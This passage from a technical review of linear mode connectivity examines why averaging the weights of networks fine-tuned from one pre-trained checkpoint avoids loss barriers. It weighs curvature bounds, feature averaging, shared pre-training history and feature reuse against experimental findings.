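ReLU adds an error of its own, and Bürgin and colleagues show that this also falls quickly as the changes get smaller. Their theorem covers one layer with normally distributed inputs. If each neuron's trained part is at most a share β of its shared part, as measured by their effect on the inputs, the error is at most on the order of β^(3/2). Averaging fails only on inputs where the neuron is active in just one of the networks. The share of such inputs is roughly proportional to β, and the error on them is also proportional to β, so the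 mean squared error is proportional to β³ and its square root to β^(3/2). Halving the changes made by fine-tuning would cut the limit on the error by a factor of about 2.8. The theorem does not require the shared part to be random, so it could be pre-trained weights, but Bürgin and colleagues did not test the theorem on fine-tuned models.

The direct evidence for fine-tuned models comes from the cross-task linearity paper by Zhou and colleagues, who averaged the weights of vision transformers fine-tuned on the same task, either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. In the last seven blocks, the averaged network's activations had almost the same direction and length as the average of the original networks' activations. They were clearly less similar to the activations of the individual networks. Across groups of three networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the accuracy of the averaged network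 increased with the accuracy of the logit ensemble.

They offer a partial proof of why this happens. For networks A and B, the deviation of an output from the average is at most

½a(1 − a)λ‖A − B‖²

plus an error term that grows with the cube of the distances from a reference point. Here λ limits how sharply the output, not the loss, bends with the weights. This is the curvature bound again, applied one step earlier, and the measured deviations correlated strongly with it. Since a bent output is the only source of downward curvature in the loss, feature averaging and the curvature bound describe the same condition, inside the network and in weight space respectively.

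### Pre-training as a long shared start

Neyshabur and colleagues interpret their results by likening pre-training to a very long version of the shared initial training that connects copies of a network in instability analysis.

Fine-tuning changes the task and therefore the loss landscape. A network that has settled under the pre-training loss may not have settled under the fine-tuning loss, so early settling explains the absence of a barrier only if the two landscapes are similar near the pre-trained checkpoint.

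Experiments that vary the length of pre-training partly support this explanation. Copies of RoBERTa and ResNet-50 had clear barriers when they started from very early checkpoints but not from later ones. Zhou and colleagues found that more pre-training strengthens cross-task linearity. In the same experiments, one epoch of fine-tuning made the activations deviate slightly from the average, and up to 20 epochs had little further effect. Longer fine-tuning normally moves networks further from the checkpoint, so this result suggests that the cause is the state of the checkpoint rather than the distance from it.

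The length of pre-training alone does not predict the barrier. The longest-trained BERT and OLMo checkpoints sometimes gave larger barriers than earlier ones. What the network learns also matters. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlaar and Frankle that measured barriers between two points on a single training run. Pre-training on related data lowered these barriers, and pre-training on random data raised them, although both give the network a shared history.

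It is also unclear what settles early in training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* found that after an early chaotic phase, a network's training follows a nearly linear approximation. This would link early settling to the near-linear regime, because the loss has little downward curvature around a network in that regime. The link is incomplete, since Zhou and colleagues note that a strictly linear approximation does not fully explain linear connectivity.

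### General features and flat regions

Pre-training might also help because it gives every fine-tuned copy the same useful features to build on. Neyshabur and colleagues tested how much transfer depends on such features by cutting the training images of each new task into square blocks and shuffling them. Shuffling small blocks destroys shapes and textures but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. In the most extreme version, every pixel moved independently, even between colour channels.

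On photographs and clipart, the accuracy advantage of pre-trained weights shrank as the images were shuffled in smaller blocks, which supports feature reuse, but on quickdraw sketches it did not shrink consistently. Training from pre-trained weights stayed fast at every block size, while training from random weights slowed sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that some of the benefit comes from low-level image statistics rather than visual features. These experiments measured accuracy and training speed, so they leave open whether the barrier would return on shuffled images. If the barrier stayed absent even when shapes were destroyed, feature reuse could not be the main reason for connectivity.

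In Lubana and colleagues' cue experiments, fine-tuning produced a barrier at every learning rate only when the original network had learned nothing useful about the objects. Cross-task linearity was also stronger when the fine-tuning tasks resembled the pre-training task.

Useful features can't be the whole cause, because separately pre-trained networks have them too, yet averaging their weights still produces a network that performs poorly. A result that Kwok and colleagues cite suggests that useful features may not even be necessary. Sarnthein and colleagues started a student network very close to a teacher network whose weights were random, so the teacher had no learned features. The student moved far away during training but stayed linearly connected to the teacher. Kwok and colleagues do not explain this result.

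Neyshabur and colleagues propose a related explanation, that pre-trained weights guide training to a flat basin. Much of their evidence is the missing barrier itself, so the explanation is partly circular, as is the proof by Yang and colleagues.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured flatness in another way. They took one layer of a trained network at a time, moved its weights along the path back to their starting values, added random noise, and recorded how much noise the network tolerated. Layers near the output tolerated less noise than layers near the input. In networks trained from random weights, the tolerance of some layers changed abruptly partway along the path, and the team was unsure whether this meant the layer had moved to another basin. This test measures how fast the loss rises around one network, but a barrier depends on how the loss curves downward between two networks.

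One of their measurements is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that fine-tuned networks average well because their weights are closer to low-rank. The networks trained from random weights had barriers even though they had more singular values near zero than the fine-tuned ones.

### Comparing the explanations

The table compares four possible causes with the main findings. It leaves out feature averaging because that describes what happens in a successful average without explaining why it succeeds.

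| Finding | Inherited neuron roles | Small movement | Long shared start | Reuse of general features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one random network usually have a barrier | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Separately pre-trained networks average badly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Fine-tuned X-ray networks have no barrier, though they are only slightly closer together | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Partly |
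| A high learning rate brings the barrier back | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| BERT runs from one checkpoint form separate clusters | Does not fit | Partly | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| More pre-training sometimes raises the barrier in language models | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Partly |

Distance gets partial credit for the BERT clusters because grouping the runs by the distance between their weights also produced clusters. Reuse gets partial credit in the last row because Kwok and colleagues suspect, on weak evidence, that very long pre-training might make features less general. High learning rates fit the explanations based on inherited roles and a long shared start only if the large steps overwrite what pre-training had settled, and the learning-rate experiments did not test this.

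Most of these explanations are compatible. A long shared start, inherited roles and reused features all describe a pair's training history, and each is a reason to expect two fine-tuned networks to stay similar. The curvature bound gives the condition this similarity must meet in weight space, and feature averaging gives the same condition layer by layer. Saying that both networks are in one basin adds little, since under Neyshabur and colleagues' definition it mostly restates that the loss stays low between them.

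One disagreement is whether pre-training works mainly by keeping networks close or by reducing the downward curvature between them. The DomainNet distances are consistent with either explanation, but the CheXpert distances can be explained only if curvature falls at least somewhat. Another disagreement is whether the length of the shared history matters or its content. An explanation based on length fits most of the vision results but conflicts with the BERT and OLMo checkpoints and with the effect of random pre-training data.

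A looser alternative to the strictly linear account is that outputs change nonlinearly with the weights, but averaging the weights of two trained networks still roughly averages their activations. The tangent experiments that Zhou and colleagues cite are evidence against the strictly linear account for ordinary fine-tuning. That account may still hold when the learning rate is low or a penalty keeps the weights near the checkpoint.
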